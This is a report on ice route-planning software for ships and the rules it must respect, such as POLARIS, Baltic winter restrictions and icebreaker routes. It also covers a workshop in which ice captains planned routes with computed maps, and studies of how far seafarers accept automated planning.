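The ice is the same, but the ship is now at elevated risk and should go no faster than 3 knots. If someone on board with the required polar training confirms that the ice has begun to decay in warmer weather, the medium ice counts as 0 again and the score returns to 4. For a ship of the Baltic class IB, the same ice without decay scores −14 or −22, and either score calls for special consideration.

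Software can do this calculation. ABS, which sets technical standards for ships, has a tool that converts digital ice charts into risk charts for a particular ice class. But the example shows that the score can depend on what the crew sees, so a planner ashore would have to assume the worse value or ask the ship.

Developers also need to work from the full rules, because a planner built only from PAME's summary of POLARIS would be too lenient with ships below PC7. PAME writes that a ship scoring between −1 and −10 can proceed with limitations such as a lower speed, but the IMO's table lists that range as "special consideration" for ships below PC7.

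If an icebreaker will escort the ship, a crew planning from past ice data may add 10 to the score, which would turn −4 into 6. The IMO warns that 10 is an average and that the actual adjustment can vary significantly. Once the escort begins, the crew must score the actual ice ahead of the ship, including any unbroken ice at the sides if the icebreaker is narrower than the ship behind it.

The IMO also says not to treat such a method as a "Go/No Go" tool. It wants the decision left to the judgement of qualified people on board, who can consider the ship's condition, the forecast, the visibility and how the ship is likely to behave in the ice. A planner that permanently blocks every cell with a negative score gives POLARIS more authority than the IMO does. Leaving those cells out of a first draft is easier to defend, since the IMO's guidance is to avoid them when planning, but the captain should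 be able to see and reconsider them.

The IMO's suggested wording for the certificate limits a ship to operating "in accordance with the outcome" of the accepted system. A score that the guidance describes as decision support may therefore be a limit on the captain under the ship's certificate.

POLARIS includes values for the Baltic ice classes, so a planner could also calculate a score in the Baltic, although the Polar Code does not apply there. But the formula has no term for ridges or compression. Aalto University reports that ridged ice is among the most decisive factors in whether a ship needs an icebreaker, so a good score might give a captain in the Baltic too much confidence.

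### Traffic lanes in winter

A traffic separation scheme (TSS) keeps ships travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes. The IMO adopts these schemes and charts show them, so a planner can treat them as fixed for most of the year. Shore staff may notice a ship that leaves its lane. In the southern Åland Sea, between Sweden and Finland, Finnish operators monitor the traffic by AIS, according to Fintraffic's *Master's Guide Åland Sea TSS* (2023).

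In heavy ice, the easiest water may lie outside the lanes, and the responsible country's transport agency can suspend the scheme. An icebreaker captain told Lehtola and colleagues that the agencies announce suspensions well in advance, in printed notices to mariners and over Navtex, a radio service that sends text messages to ships. A suspension lasts for weeks.

Lehtola and colleagues report that the Baltic schemes are enforced in winter only in certain narrow waterways, such as port entrances, the passage between the Stockholm and Åland archipelagos, and the Quark (the narrows partway up the Gulf of Bothnia). They add that even these may close in very harsh conditions.

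The exceptions can change too. The Swedish Maritime Administration announced on its *Winter navigation* page that the schemes in the Quark would be out of use from 17 February 2025 until 2 May at the latest. A planner would have needed these dates because the lanes applied in January but not in March. It would also have needed the actual end date, since the schemes could have come back into use before 2 May.

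Other waterways may close for the season. In February 2026, the Finnish transport agency repeated a notice that a section of channel in the Archipelago Sea was closed for the winter (Traficom, 2026). A ship with a draught of up to 10 metres can go from the Gulf of Finland to the Gulf of Bothnia either between Stockholm and Åland or through the Åland archipelago. One captain explained that the archipelago route may require a pilot, and sometimes a change of pilot, which can cost more than going around.

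Even in an open channel, the chart may not match what the crew sees. Fintraffic's *Winter warning* advises that ice can move or destroy buoys and that lights may be unlit or unreliable. A planner may still plot a route between two buoys when one of them is gone.

### Port restrictions

A route in the Baltic must also end at a port where the ship can get help. Authorities set a minimum standard for icebreaker assistance at each port and change it during the winter. They base these restrictions on weather and ice conditions and on the ship's ice class and deadweight (the weight it can carry), according to *Assistance Restrictions & Ships* on Baltice, the region's joint icebreaking website.

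The minimum requirements for ships at Luleå, in northern Sweden, rose sharply during one winter. From 26 November, the Swedish Maritime Administration's *Swedish restrictions to navigation* (2025) required only ice class II, the class for ships without ice strengthening, and a deadweight of 2,000 tonnes. By 13 February, *Swedish restrictions to navigation* (2026) required ice class IA, a deadweight of 4,000 tonnes and at least 2,000 tonnes of cargo.

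These restrictions determine which ships get icebreaker help. They don't in themselves forbid a ship to sail, but a captain whose ship doesn't meet them would be counting on getting through without that help. A planner that uses only depth and speed could recommend the same route to Luleå in both months.

The Swedish Maritime Administration gives six days' notice of stricter rules where possible, according to its winter shipping handbook, *Vintersjöfart 2025–2026* (2025). Relaxed rules take effect immediately. The administration can also exempt a ship for one voyage if it has icebreakers to spare or the forecast is good. A captain planning a longer voyage may therefore not know at departure which rules will apply on arrival.

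The handbook's conditions include the ship's draught. The ship must float between two marks that show where its hull is suited to ice, and the administration refuses to assist ships that float too high or too low. The same ship might qualify for assistance with a full cargo but not when nearly empty. A planner that already uses the draught to check the water depth could also check this condition if someone gave it the two marks.

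Estonia sets its requirements by ice class and engine power, while Finland uses ice class and deadweight, as Traficom's *Ice Classes of Ships* explains. A planner covering the Gulf of Finland therefore needs the engine power for one coast and the deadweight for the other. From 11 February 2026, *Navigational Warning No 13* (2026) from Transpordiamet, the Estonian transport administration, required ships that needed an icebreaker at the Tallinn-area ports to have ice class 1C and a main engine of at least 1,600 kilowatts. *Navigational Warning No 16* (2026) then set ice class 1B and 2,000 kilowatts for Sillamäe. Transpordiamet issued each warning only three days before it took effect.

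### DIRWAYs and icebreaker priorities

Ships bound for ports with restrictions in the Gulf of Bothnia report by radio when they pass 60° N. If they are going to the Quark or beyond, they call Bothnia VTS, the shore traffic service, 20 nautical miles before the Nordvalen lighthouse. The Swedish Maritime Administration says the traffic service then gives them the waypoints of the ice route, called the DIRWAY, and the position and radio channel of the icebreaker that set them. Ships can also email in advance to learn the route.

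For a ship sailing on its own, the DIRWAY is advice. One very experienced captain told Lehtola and colleagues, "The route is there for a reason, but it is still advice." *Winter Navigation Service (WNS)*, which describes a service for sending this information to ships, calls the waypoints a recommended route. The waypoints are meant to let ships sail without icebreaker assistance for as long as possible, and ships remain responsible for their own safe navigation.

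The same captain said that some crews follow the DIRWAY exactly, because they fear losing help if they stray from it at all. An experienced navigator may move to a nearby track that looks easier. Although the DIRWAY is advice, ships typically ask permission before leaving it because the icebreakers concentrate their help along it. A ship that gets stuck there can expect help soon, while a ship alone 50 miles away may wait a long time. In the two-route example, whether the wait on route B was 24 hours or much longer would depend on how close the route was to the DIRWAY.

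Once an icebreaker starts assisting a ship, its instructions "must be complied with", according to the Swedish Maritime Administration's *Winter Navigation 2023–2024* (2023). The 2025–26 edition has the same rule. The icebreaker decides when to tow and can require the ship to use full engine power. The administration refuses help to ships that ignore restrictions, traffic directions or an icebreaker's orders. Captains could reasonably wonder whether a DIRWAY counts as a traffic direction, which might explain why some follow it so closely.

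According to Fintraffic's *The winter navigation question*, each ship arriving in a Finnish or Swedish assistance area for the first time in a season must also answer yes or no to whether it will comply with the general instructions on icebreaker assistance. Answering "no" affects the help the ship gets later at Finnish ports. The captain of an unescorted ship can still choose the route, but the ship may lose assistance as a result.

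Fintraffic (2023), which runs Finland's shore traffic services, describes their navigational assistance as advisory and leaves the master responsible for manoeuvring. In exceptional situations, the services can also give instructions. A master who can't follow these for a valid safety reason must tell the services immediately, according to the guide to the Hanko area (Fintraffic, 2023).

A ship that follows every rule may still have to wait for an icebreaker. Swedish icebreakers first help ships in danger, then passenger ships and ships going to or from Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden or Germany. An icebreaker's captain can change this order for practical reasons. The administration can also refuse or postpone help to a ship that meets the formal requirements if reports show that it copes badly with ice and holds up other traffic.

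A route must also account for national borders, because each country's icebreakers work in its own waters. One captain told Lehtola and colleagues that in principle Finnish icebreakers will not help a ship that enters Estonian waters. The easier ice in the Gulf of Finland may be on either side, depending on the wind, so a planner could send a ship across the border to save an hour without showing that it would then depend on another country's icebreakers.

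In practice, countries often share icebreakers, according to Aalto University. In February 2026, with ships stuck in the worst Baltic ice since 2010–11, The Maritime Executive's *Cargo Ships Are Becoming Stuck in the Baltic* (2026) reported that Russian icebreakers were assisting in the Gulf of Finland alongside those of other countries. Finland denied that it had been forced to call them in. Backman, Alm and colleagues wrote *Vintersjöfart i en föränderlig värld* (2026) in response to a Swedish government request for closer cooperation with Finland, so the division between those two countries may become less strict.

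Lehtola and colleagues see route planners as useful in conditions between two extremes. In summer, ships follow the traffic separation scheme. In the worst winters, ridged ice covers the sea and ships must follow the icebreakers, so captains have little choice of route, with or without a planner. Between these extremes, a captain can start from the shortest route through the traffic lanes and leave it wherever that makes the voyage safer or quicker.

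### Canada's northern waters and the Northern Sea Route

Canadian law limits where a ship may go, but the Ice Superintendent's recommended routes are mostly advice. According to Transport Canada, the country's Arctic shipping regulations incorporate the Polar Code with some Canadian changes. Transport Canada's guidelines offer two alternatives to POLARIS. The Zone Date System sets fixed dates when each class of ship may enter each zone. The Arctic Ice Regime Shipping System (AIRSS) scores the ice much as POLARIS does, but with Canadian values.

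The dates are easy for a planner to use because they don't depend on the current ice. This also makes them less precise, since a zone may be open by date but full of heavy ice. The two scoring methods use actual ice conditions but need better data. The regulations also require an ice regime routing message, and Transport Canada's *Arctic Ice Regime Shipping System (AIRSS) Standard* provides a template for it.

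Under Canada's Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act, a pollution prevention officer can also order a ship to leave or stay out of a safety control zone when ice or weather makes that necessary for safety. These orders are binding, but the captain ordinarily still chooses the route.

Russia exercises more control before the voyage begins. A ship needs a permit to enter the Northern Sea Route, along Russia's Arctic coast, so the authorities ashore can prevent a voyage that the captain and the planner both consider safe. The IMO describes the Russian system as an Ice Certificate plus the ice pilot assistance that the route's navigation rules prescribe. The permit is binding, but the IMO's description doesn't make clear whether a later instruction from shore to take a particular track is an order or a recommendation. A captain would need to check the current rules and the terms of the permit.

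### Which requirements a planner can read

Much of this information is now available as data, although some of it still reaches the captain only by radio or through experience.

| Requirement | What a planner can read | What the captain learns another way |
|---|---|---|
| Polar voyage planning | Depths, past ice and mapped wildlife areas | The manual's procedures, and whether a refuge is usable |
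| POLARIS | Ice charts and the risk values | Ice thickness and decay, where the crew must judge them |
| TSS | The lanes on the chart | Winter suspensions, from notices and Navtex |
| Port restrictions | Published limits, once someone enters them with the ship's details | Exemptions and refusals, from the authorities |
| DIRWAY | Waypoints in Finland's open data | Late changes, and permission to deviate, by radio |
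| Icebreaker help | Positions of ships and icebreakers from AIS | Whom the icebreaker will help next, by radio and experience |
| Canadian limits | Zone dates, and scores from ice charts | Recommended routes and orders, from shore |

The DIRWAY has moved furthest towards automation. In 2019, Lehtola and colleagues wrote that full automation still required, among other steps, sending it directly to ships' navigation systems. Digitraffic's *Marine traffic* page for Finland's open maritime data now offers DIRWAYs in machine-readable form, along with nautical warnings, ship positions and faults in buoys and lights. It is unclear how many route planners use them.

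A warning in machine-readable form can still be hard for software to use. Digitraffic provides no metadata for its nautical warnings, so route-planning software may have to extract from the text which lanes are closed and for how long. Because a mistake could send the ship into a closed channel, the captain has good reason to read the original notice.

Data feeds also change. In November 2025, Digitraffic's *New winter navigation API released* (2025) announced a new connection for winter navigation data. The old connection stayed available until the end of the month, but Digitraffic had stopped updating its data. A planner still using it would have received waypoints in the usual format, with no obvious sign that they were out of date. The officer on watch could have noticed by comparing them with the waypoints Bothnia VTS gave over the radio.

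## What ice captains did with computed route information

On 15 December 2017, eight seafarers met at Novia University of Applied Sciences in Turku, Finland, to plan four winter voyages in the Baltic. Lehtola and colleagues (2019) organised the workshop to find out what experienced ice navigators consider that route-planning software leaves out, and whether maps from their own planner, ICEPATHFINDER, would help. Few developers have consulted ice navigators this way. In *Pathfinding and optimization for vessels in ice*, Tran, Browne and colleagues (2023) reviewed 32 studies of ice routing and named only two that checked their routes with experts, one of them by Lehtola's team.

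### The exercise

Six of the eight were experienced ice navigators. Two were icebreaker captains and two were captains of large tankers, each with 15 to 30 years of experience. The other two had 10 to 15 years and worked on medium-sized cargo ships. One was a captain and former ice pilot, and the other alternated between captain and chief officer.

The last two were deck ratings, sailors below officer rank, who had limited time at sea and no experience of navigating in ice. The researchers included them to see what someone new to ice would do. The two ratings worked together on one plan per route, so there were seven plans for each route.

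The researchers divided the participants into two groups that they considered equally experienced. Each group planned two routes without the planner's maps before lunch and two with them afterwards, and the groups had the maps for different routes. Any comparison is therefore between about three plans from one group and four from the other. Participants could discuss each exercise once everyone had finished it. Because the maps always came second, practice or these discussions may explain some of the apparent effect of the maps.

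Everyone received the start and end points, paper charts, pencils, compasses and the Finnish Meteorological Institute's ice map for the day. They could also view satellite radar images on tablets. The researchers supplied a wind map for the route from Kemi and assumed unremarkable wind for the other three routes.

Participants who had the planner's speed and time maps could also see the area marked as best, but the researchers never showed anyone the computed route. The captains therefore had a strong hint about where to go, but no waypoints to accept or reject.

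All the ice data came from February and March 2011, when conditions were difficult. An experienced ice captain who did not attend helped choose the routes.

| Route | Date of the ice data | Main choice for the planner's users and the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Oulu to London | 3 February 2011 | How to leave the ridged ice, then whether to go straight or swing west |
| Kotka to Gdansk | 1 March 2011 | Whether to keep to the usual lanes or move towards Estonia |
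| Hamina to Rauma | 15 March 2011 | Whether to stay near the Finnish coast, and which way to pass Åland |
| Kemi to Hamburg | 20 March 2011 | Whether to go straight down the Gulf of Bothnia or along the Swedish coast |

Most participants did not follow the researchers' strict instructions to write down numerical waypoints. Where a traffic separation scheme applied, they commonly just noted that they would follow it, and they treated the harbour entrances the same way, evidently because they saw little to decide in these areas.

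This makes the plans less useful as a benchmark for other planners, one of the researchers' intended uses. The published coordinates also seem to contain a mistake. They put the end of the Hamina–Rauma route at about 65° N, next to the start of the Oulu route, although Rauma is about four degrees farther south.

### Keeping away from the fastest water

The route from Hamina runs west through the Gulf of Finland. A large channel had opened in the ice near the Finnish coast, and the time map showed it as the best area. One experienced captain who had the maps planned a route closer to the coast than the control group did, because "the way looks easier closer to the coast". The other captains stayed farther out.

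They were worried about strong southerly winds, which can push the ice against the islands along that coast. A ship sailing between two ridges is then likely to become beset when the gap closes, and may run aground while stuck. One of the more experienced participants had considered the coastal route and decided it was "not worth it" because the ice gets packed there.

The exercise included no such wind, so the captains were allowing for a danger they knew from experience. Lehtola and colleagues conclude that the marked area had a "negligible guiding effect". Even the captain who went closer to the coast may not have been following the planner, because the ordinary ice map showed the same channel.

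Nobody checked whether the captains were right and the planner was wrong. The researchers did not estimate how likely a southerly wind was that day, or how much time the captains lost by avoiding the coast. A captain who always avoids that coast will sometimes escape a disaster but will waste several hours on other trips.

Farther along the same route, one participant went through the Archipelago Sea while everyone else chose the passage nearer Stockholm. The ice in the Archipelago Sea is fast ice, which the islands hold in place, and ICEPATHFINDER does not consider whether fast ice is an advantage. This participant had the maps, but also came from near the archipelago and had been an ice pilot. The researchers think this background may explain the choice.

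On the route from Kotka to Gdansk, the maps made no visible difference. Two participants, one with the maps and one without, planned routes closer to the Estonian coast to find easier ice, and the rest followed the summer traffic lanes. A participant who favoured the Estonian side explained that ships change sides every winter depending on the wind.

The same participant said that on board, the crew assesses the risks before accepting such a plan, discusses the dangerous areas together and sets alarms in ECDIS. In Turku, participants could not discuss a route until they had finished planning it, so the researchers collected individual first drafts. Colleagues might have talked a captain out of some of these drafts or persuaded the captain to trust the maps more.

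### Where the maps seemed to matter

The clearest difference between the groups appeared on the route from Kemi to Hamburg. The control group turned west towards Sweden south of the Quark. They explained that the wind was pushing the ice towards Finland, and that the Swedish side had deeper water and generally lighter ice. Most of the captains with the computed maps went straight down the gulf. The ice there looked thick on the ice map, but the computed maps showed that it would hardly slow this ship, which had the high Baltic ice class IA Super.

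The straight routes matched the one ICEPATHFINDER had computed, but this is weak evidence that they were better, because the people who drew them had been looking at ICEPATHFINDER's maps. The control group had no speed map, so they had to estimate how fast the ship could go, and if they estimated cautiously, they would have chosen a route to the west.

The researchers also had the AIS track of a similar ship that made the voyage that day, and they used it to show where the DIRWAY probably ran near Kemi. They do not discuss whether this ship went straight or west after the Quark, though its route there would have been a more independent check on the two groups.

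One very experienced captain surprised the researchers by choosing the Swedish coast even with the maps available. This captain said an ice chart layer on ECDIS would be useful, and that a poor internet connection sometimes keeps crews from studying the chart at all. The survey in Nautilus Federation's *Navigating the icy water of the polar regions* also lists data connectivity among the constraints on ice navigators.

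Lehtola and colleagues think the captain wanted to see the raw ice data behind the maps. Without it, they write, the captain was "obliged to distrust the routing tool" and took a safer route. This explanation is plausible but doesn't quite fit their study design, since every participant had that day's ice map. The captain lacked a single display showing both the ice chart and the computed result. The captain may also have preferred the Swedish coast for the same reasons as the control group. The captain's remark is good evidence of wanting to check the planner against the ice, but it doesn't establish that a chart layer would have changed the route.

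Before the Quark, the routes differed because ICEPATHFINDER's route headed directly for open water, while the captains tried to guess where the icebreakers' DIRWAY would be. One captain's plan relied on an icebreaker for the first stretch out of Kemi.

The same question arose on the route from Oulu, where thick ice and ridges covered the northern end of the gulf. One participant expected to need an icebreaker until the ice became easier. Musharraf, Liu and Smith write in *Understanding Crew Estimations for Icebreaker Assistance in Ice-Covered Waters* that researchers don't understand well how crews make such judgements.

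Participants with the maps left Oulu by a more southerly route than the control group. They had asked where the DIRWAY was, received no specific answer and assumed that it followed that route. One of them remarked that the time map showed "clearly where one can steam". If they inferred the DIRWAY's location from the map, they were relying on a planner that had no data on it. A captain who made the same assumption at sea might end up where the ship could move fast but was far from the icebreakers. However, a real captain could have radioed for the waypoints, so the error is partly a product of the exercise.

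Farther south on this route, the most experienced captains went straight, expecting "easy ice and open water". The less experienced steered towards Sweden to avoid getting stuck, which Lehtola and colleagues consider somewhat unnecessary in such thin ice.

They conclude that the less experienced participants in particular planned better with the maps. The following year, two of them, Lehtola and Montewka (2020), similarly argued in *Can AI become a salty seadog?* that less experienced ice navigators could benefit significantly from technology that incorporates the knowledge of experienced mariners.

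The workshop gives this conclusion only modest support. The researchers do not report a travel time or level of risk for each plan, so "better" largely means closer to what they thought was a good route. The Oulu result may even count against the conclusion, because if the two groups were equally experienced, some of the less experienced participants probably had the maps and still swung west.

### The deck ratings and the sense of security

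Lehtola and colleagues predicted that the deck ratings would only follow the planner's suggestions, and they report that this happened. They do not give the ratings' reasons or say what the ratings did on the two routes for which they had no maps.

Planning a voyage isn't normally a rating's job, and these ratings had no experience of ice, so they had little basis for questioning the coloured area. Their behaviour reasonably illustrates over-reliance (following a system's output without the checking that the situation calls for), but we can infer little from it about junior officers, who have at least been trained to plan a route.

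The ratings' plan also affects the other results because it was one of only three or four in its group. On the two routes for which the ratings had the maps, their plan would have made the maps look more influential among ice navigators than they were.

A paper plan also can't show whether the ratings could have carried it out. *An Analysis of Factors Influencing Ice Management Performance* reports a simulator experiment on a different task, using a ship to control the ice around it. Novices who had decision-support software adopted the experts' strategies but worked more slowly and less precisely. Someone who copies a good route may still get into trouble when the ice no longer matches the plan.

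Experienced participants also found the maps reassuring. One said that having them in addition to the ice map "gives a sense of security", because a decision could then rest on more than one source. These sources were only partly independent, however. The Finnish Meteorological Institute supplied the ice map and the ice data behind both of the other maps, so an error at the institute could have appeared in all three.

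Lehtola and colleagues similarly warn that this sense of security might have severe consequences if a systematic error affected all the information products. They recommend that future planners include probabilities showing how reliable their results are.

The researchers did not test whether anyone would catch a deliberate mistake in a map. The Hamina route suggests that captains would catch mistakes that would take the ship somewhere they already distrust. A plausible but wrong route through unfamiliar water would be much harder to catch, and the workshop offers no evidence about how often captains would do so.

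### What the captains said was missing

Every participant who had only the ice map objected to planning a route from it, saying they would ask for the DIRWAYs and look in the AIS data for open channels. Several of their remarks were about following other ships. One would "follow a big and strong ship", and another preferred to follow someone especially in the Åland archipelago, where a channel can freeze shut within hours in very cold weather. ICEPATHFINDER's estimate from past traffic could not replace following a ship.

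The captain of a leading ship may not want other ships to follow. One tanker captain said, "We do not like it when the smaller vessels follow us." Ice can suddenly slow the leading ship, and the one behind may then run into it. A planner that sent small ships along a large ship's fresh track would use the large ship as an icebreaker without its captain's consent.

Participants also wanted the planner to account for compression, which one called the most challenging thing in ice navigation. Another pointed out that compression has a direction, so a ship may be able to cross an area in one direction but not another. To show this, the speed map would need a different speed for each heading, and the planner would need a wind forecast.

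An icebreaker captain questioned how far ahead anyone could forecast. A 48-hour wind forecast may underestimate the conditions, and icebreakers typically make decisions less than 24 hours ahead. The captain also wanted "damage control", a plan for what to do if conditions turned out worse than the previous day's forecast. A single best route doesn't include such a plan, even when it is based on a good forecast.

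The two icebreaker captains disagreed about old ice maps. One listed the history of the ice among what the workshop lacked, along with DIRWAYs, weather predictions and the positions of other ships. The other called historic ice maps "useless" and said only the forecast was worthwhile. This was the only real disagreement the researchers noticed. A planner built on expert advice would therefore depend on which expert its developers asked. Lehtola and colleagues recommend using artificial intelligence to analyse past ice and weather data for areas where the weather changes quickly.

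One participant questioned whether ice class reliably indicates how a ship performs. Ships used to have more power than their class required, but builders now design them to meet the minimum. A captain who remembers how an older IA Super ship handled might therefore overestimate a new one, as might a planner that uses a model based on the older ship.

One participant found the speed and time maps interesting but complained that they showed only the route the computer had calculated as fastest. The participant said it would be nice to have an ice chart on top for comparison.

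However, the captains did not want all the underlying data. To the researchers' surprise, nobody used the satellite radar images. One icebreaker captain said that even skilled people may misread them, with serious results, and both icebreaker captains recommended the ice maps. They wanted a specialist's interpretation of the ice, separate from the planner's route.

Later developers have tried to supply some of this. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a project, IceCast, that set out to combine AIS data, the icebreakers' waypoints and an ice thickness map made automatically from satellite radar images. The crew would not have to interpret the images themselves, but they would depend on the software to do it correctly.

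At least one captain was willing to leave more to the software in advance. This captain liked the Oulu speed map because it showed that an IA Super ship could manage part of a ridged area well, while another part was a "No-Go zone". The captain proposed dividing all ice-covered water into "go" and "no-go" areas, although the IMO advises against using POLARIS that way.

### How much weight the workshop can bear

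Six ice navigators on one day are too few to represent captains in general. They all had experience in the Baltic, where icebreakers are usually within reach, so their habits may not carry over to a ship alone in the Arctic. They had about as much time as they needed, and a bad choice didn't leave a ship stuck in the ice.

Lehtola and colleagues were also testing their own planner. They chose the routes, made the predictions, interviewed the participants and judged the plans. But they reported results unflattering to the planner, including the marked area that most captains ignored, which makes their account easier to trust.

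In *Path-Planning on a Spherical Surface with Disturbances and Exclusion Zones*, PolarRoute's developers Smith, Hall, Coombs and colleagues compared PolarRoute with ICEPATHFINDER between a point in the Baltic near Stockholm's latitude and the workshop's starting point off Kemi. PolarRoute's route was only 5.3 kilometres shorter but 10.8 hours faster, because it avoided an area of dense ice that ICEPATHFINDER's route went through. In artificial examples, ICEPATHFINDER's routes sometimes crossed cells that should have been inaccessible.

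A rival's developers calculated both travel times, and the workshop participants saw ICEPATHFINDER's maps but not its route, so the comparison does not directly show that anyone in Turku was misled. It is still a reason not to treat every departure from the marked area as a captain's mistake.

Tran and colleagues classify the workshop as face validation, in which developers consult experts about routes. They distinguish asking experts to plan a route from asking them to comment on a proposed one. The Turku researchers asked captains to plan routes. Showing them a proposed route would be closer to what happens when a planner sends waypoints to the bridge, and captains might behave differently then, because rejecting a finished route can take more effort than drawing their own.

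Tran and colleagues warn that face validation may miss uncertain factors. A voyage is a harder test, and in the one field trial they found, by Jeong and colleagues in 2018, predicted and actual speeds differed by 0 to 50%. If ICEPATHFINDER's predicted speeds were similarly inaccurate in the Gulf of Bothnia, the case for going straight would have been much weaker than it looked on the map.

### From choosing a route to having the last word

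The workshop shows some reasons why captains leave the water a planner recommends, and it suggests that inexperienced people are likely to stay in it. The researchers did not ask who should make the final decision. Participants had full and unchallenged authority from the start, because they could ignore the maps without explaining themselves to a company, a charterer or an icebreaker.

The captains knew things that were missing from the planner, and the Hamina route is the best example. This is arguably a reason to give captains the last word, but it would become weaker if developers added the missing information. Lehtola and colleagues treat that information, including live AIS analysis and data from the ship's sensors, as something to add on the way to full automation. Staff ashore could also receive much of it, and might then claim to know as much as the captain does.

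The deck ratings raise the opposite problem. A captain new to ice may have every right to refuse a route but not know what could be wrong with it. The captain then keeps formal authority, but the planner in effect chooses the route. A stronger right of refusal would not help much, but training or a second opinion from an ice navigator might.

Commercial pressure came up only in the feedback on the maps. One participant said that companies plan the same schedules in summer and winter and may forget that ice can be severe. Ships then try to make up lost time by going faster or taking the Kiel Canal. Another comment was that shipowners and harbours welcome any tool that estimates arrival times.

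A captain could use a time map to show the company that its schedule is unrealistic. The company could use the same map to ask why the ship lost four hours by keeping away from the Finnish coast. To learn how captains respond to that question, researchers would have to give them specific routes, including some bad ones, and tell them that the company expects them to follow these routes.

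## What seafarers say they will accept

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with ice captains. The closest evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which seafarers said what help they want from software and which decisions they want to keep. Few of these concern ice. Most concern ordinary route planning, collision avoidance or largely autonomous ships, and a captain could easily accept software for one task and refuse it for another.

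### Help with information

The interviews that Thistle and colleagues analysed relate most closely to a captain's work in ice. In February 2024, researchers spent four weeks on a Canadian icebreaker in the Strait of Belle Isle, off Newfoundland, and interviewed nine of the crew, from the captain to a cadet. Their experience in ice ranged from less than a year to more than 30 years. The researchers asked the crew how they plan a route and navigate through ice, but did not test a route planner with them.

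One crew member wanted a program that could place waypoints accurately on a satellite image or an ice chart. A captain in Turku asked for much the same thing. Thistle and colleagues think such an overlay would help officers who later follow the route to see why it was drawn that way. They also want someone to study, before a ship installs overlays, how crews would use them, because new bridge technology often frustrates crews when it is unreliable, hard to use or separate from the equipment they already have.

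In ice-free waters, seafarers also tend to welcome automated help with data. Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy aweigh*, studied a fuel-saving route planner for ordinary sea voyages with 20 experienced seafarers in a ship simulator and 48 online. Before using it, participants rated their preference for each part of route planning from 1 (completely prefer a human) to 6 (completely prefer automation). The average was 3.9 for gathering data and 4.0 for analysing it, but 2.8 for making the decision and 3.0 for carrying it out. A score of 3 means "somewhat prefer human", so these seafarers leaned towards deciding for themselves but did not firmly reject automation.

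*Bridging the Gap on the Bridge* (2025), which included an online survey of 65 seafarers, found the same preference for automating information processing and leaving decisions to humans. Both studies come from the University of Lübeck, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be.

Norwegian officers also seem comfortable with the automation they have. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology*, combines observations and interviews on highly automated car ferries with a survey of 2,016 bridge officers. The officers generally trusted the systems on board and regarded them as an extension of their tools. Their trust depended on seeing the system sail the ship with what they considered good seamanship.

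The only captain in these sources who commented publicly on a planner for ice was also positive. Will Whatley, captain of the *Sir David Attenborough*, told Wenger that the British Antarctic Survey's planner was unusual in considering ice and would reduce fuel use. Whatley was "very curious to see how it will perform in the ice". Whatley's employer had developed the planner and the trial was just starting, so the remark shows only a willingness to try it.

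### A route the crew can change and check

Zoubir and colleagues also tested whether participants found a planner more acceptable when they could edit its suggested routes. Each participant planned three voyages of two to five days, trying to use as little fuel as possible. They drew one route on a digital chart. For another voyage they used a planner that suggested routes, and for the remaining one they could also drag the planner's waypoints or add new ones. The planner recalculated the time and fuel each time they saved an edit. The order of the tools varied between participants, and those in the simulator had to keep watch and avoid collisions while they planned.

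The table gives the average ratings for trust and for autonomy, meaning the feeling of being in control of one's actions and goals.

| Rating | Chart only | Planner | Planner with editable routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the simulator, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trust online, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Autonomy in the simulator, from 1 to 6 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Autonomy online, from 1 to 6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

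Participants found the planner easier to use than the chart, but they didn't clearly trust it more or feel more in control until they could edit its routes. The largest gain, in simulator trust, was measured among 18 people. One participant found the editing "a bit time-consuming". The researchers measured only opinions, so we don't know whether the edited routes used less fuel or were safer.

In interviews after the simulator exercise, 18 of the 20 participants talked about their freedom to choose or modify a route. Twelve said that responsibility stayed with the user, and participants often said they could ignore a suggestion they disagreed with. Ignoring a suggestion was easy in the simulator because no charterer had already seen the suggested arrival time.

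The Canadian crew already had this freedom at sea, and they ranked fuel and other expenses below safety and time. On nights without urgent work, they sometimes went slowly so the noise wouldn't disturb people sleeping. A planner that minimised time would count those hours as a loss. If commercial ships are as different as the crew believed, a merchant captain might need a company policy to get the freedom that an edit button gave the Lübeck participants. Such policies may be rare, since only 11% of respondents in an industry survey of 130 maritime professionals had a formal policy on AI (IMarEST, 2026).

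Many of the Lübeck participants also wanted to check the planner themselves. Sixteen mentioned seeing the data, for instance to compare wave heights with the suggested route and work out the reasons for it. Some wanted to know how recent the weather data was. Others suggested a traffic-light signal for the certainty of the result, but Zoubir and colleagues conclude that seafarers' trust depended more on cross-checking than on a reliability score from the software. In ice, the data to check against may be a specialist's ice chart, since the captains in Turku did not use the raw satellite images.

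A check like this can reveal a practical requirement that the software missed. One suggested route went through the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and mainland Italy, but the planner did not account for the ship needing a pilot there. A seafarer who knew about the pilot requirement could reject the route without understanding the algorithm.

*Explainable decision support for icebreaker assistance estimation*, a 2026 study by researchers at Aalto University, describes a model that predicts whether a ship in the Baltic will need an icebreaker. To explain the predictions, its developers added SHAP, a method that estimates how far each input moved a prediction above or below the model's average. A captain could see, for example, whether the ice or the ship's own characteristics had raised the estimate. The researchers checked the explanations against historical Baltic data but left seafarers'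 trust for later research. A clear explanation could also make a captain more willing to accept a wrong prediction.

Mashrura Musharraf of Aalto University proposes that operators should be able to override AI route-planning tools in ice, that the tools should give clear reasons, and that experienced ice navigators should help design them. She also says developers should keep adapting the tools to operators' feedback and to changing ice. Ice captains have not said they would use a tool that met these principles, but the principles are close to what seafarers in other studies asked for.

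The longest list of conditions comes from Norway and concerns autonomous ships. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes how Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik sorted written comments from 1,009 captains and mates into 12 topics. The respondents wanted the ability to take manual control, backup systems that check one another, training, equipment that is simple to use, and a long, gradual introduction with a crew on board. One wanted competent outsiders to examine the companies' proposals critically.

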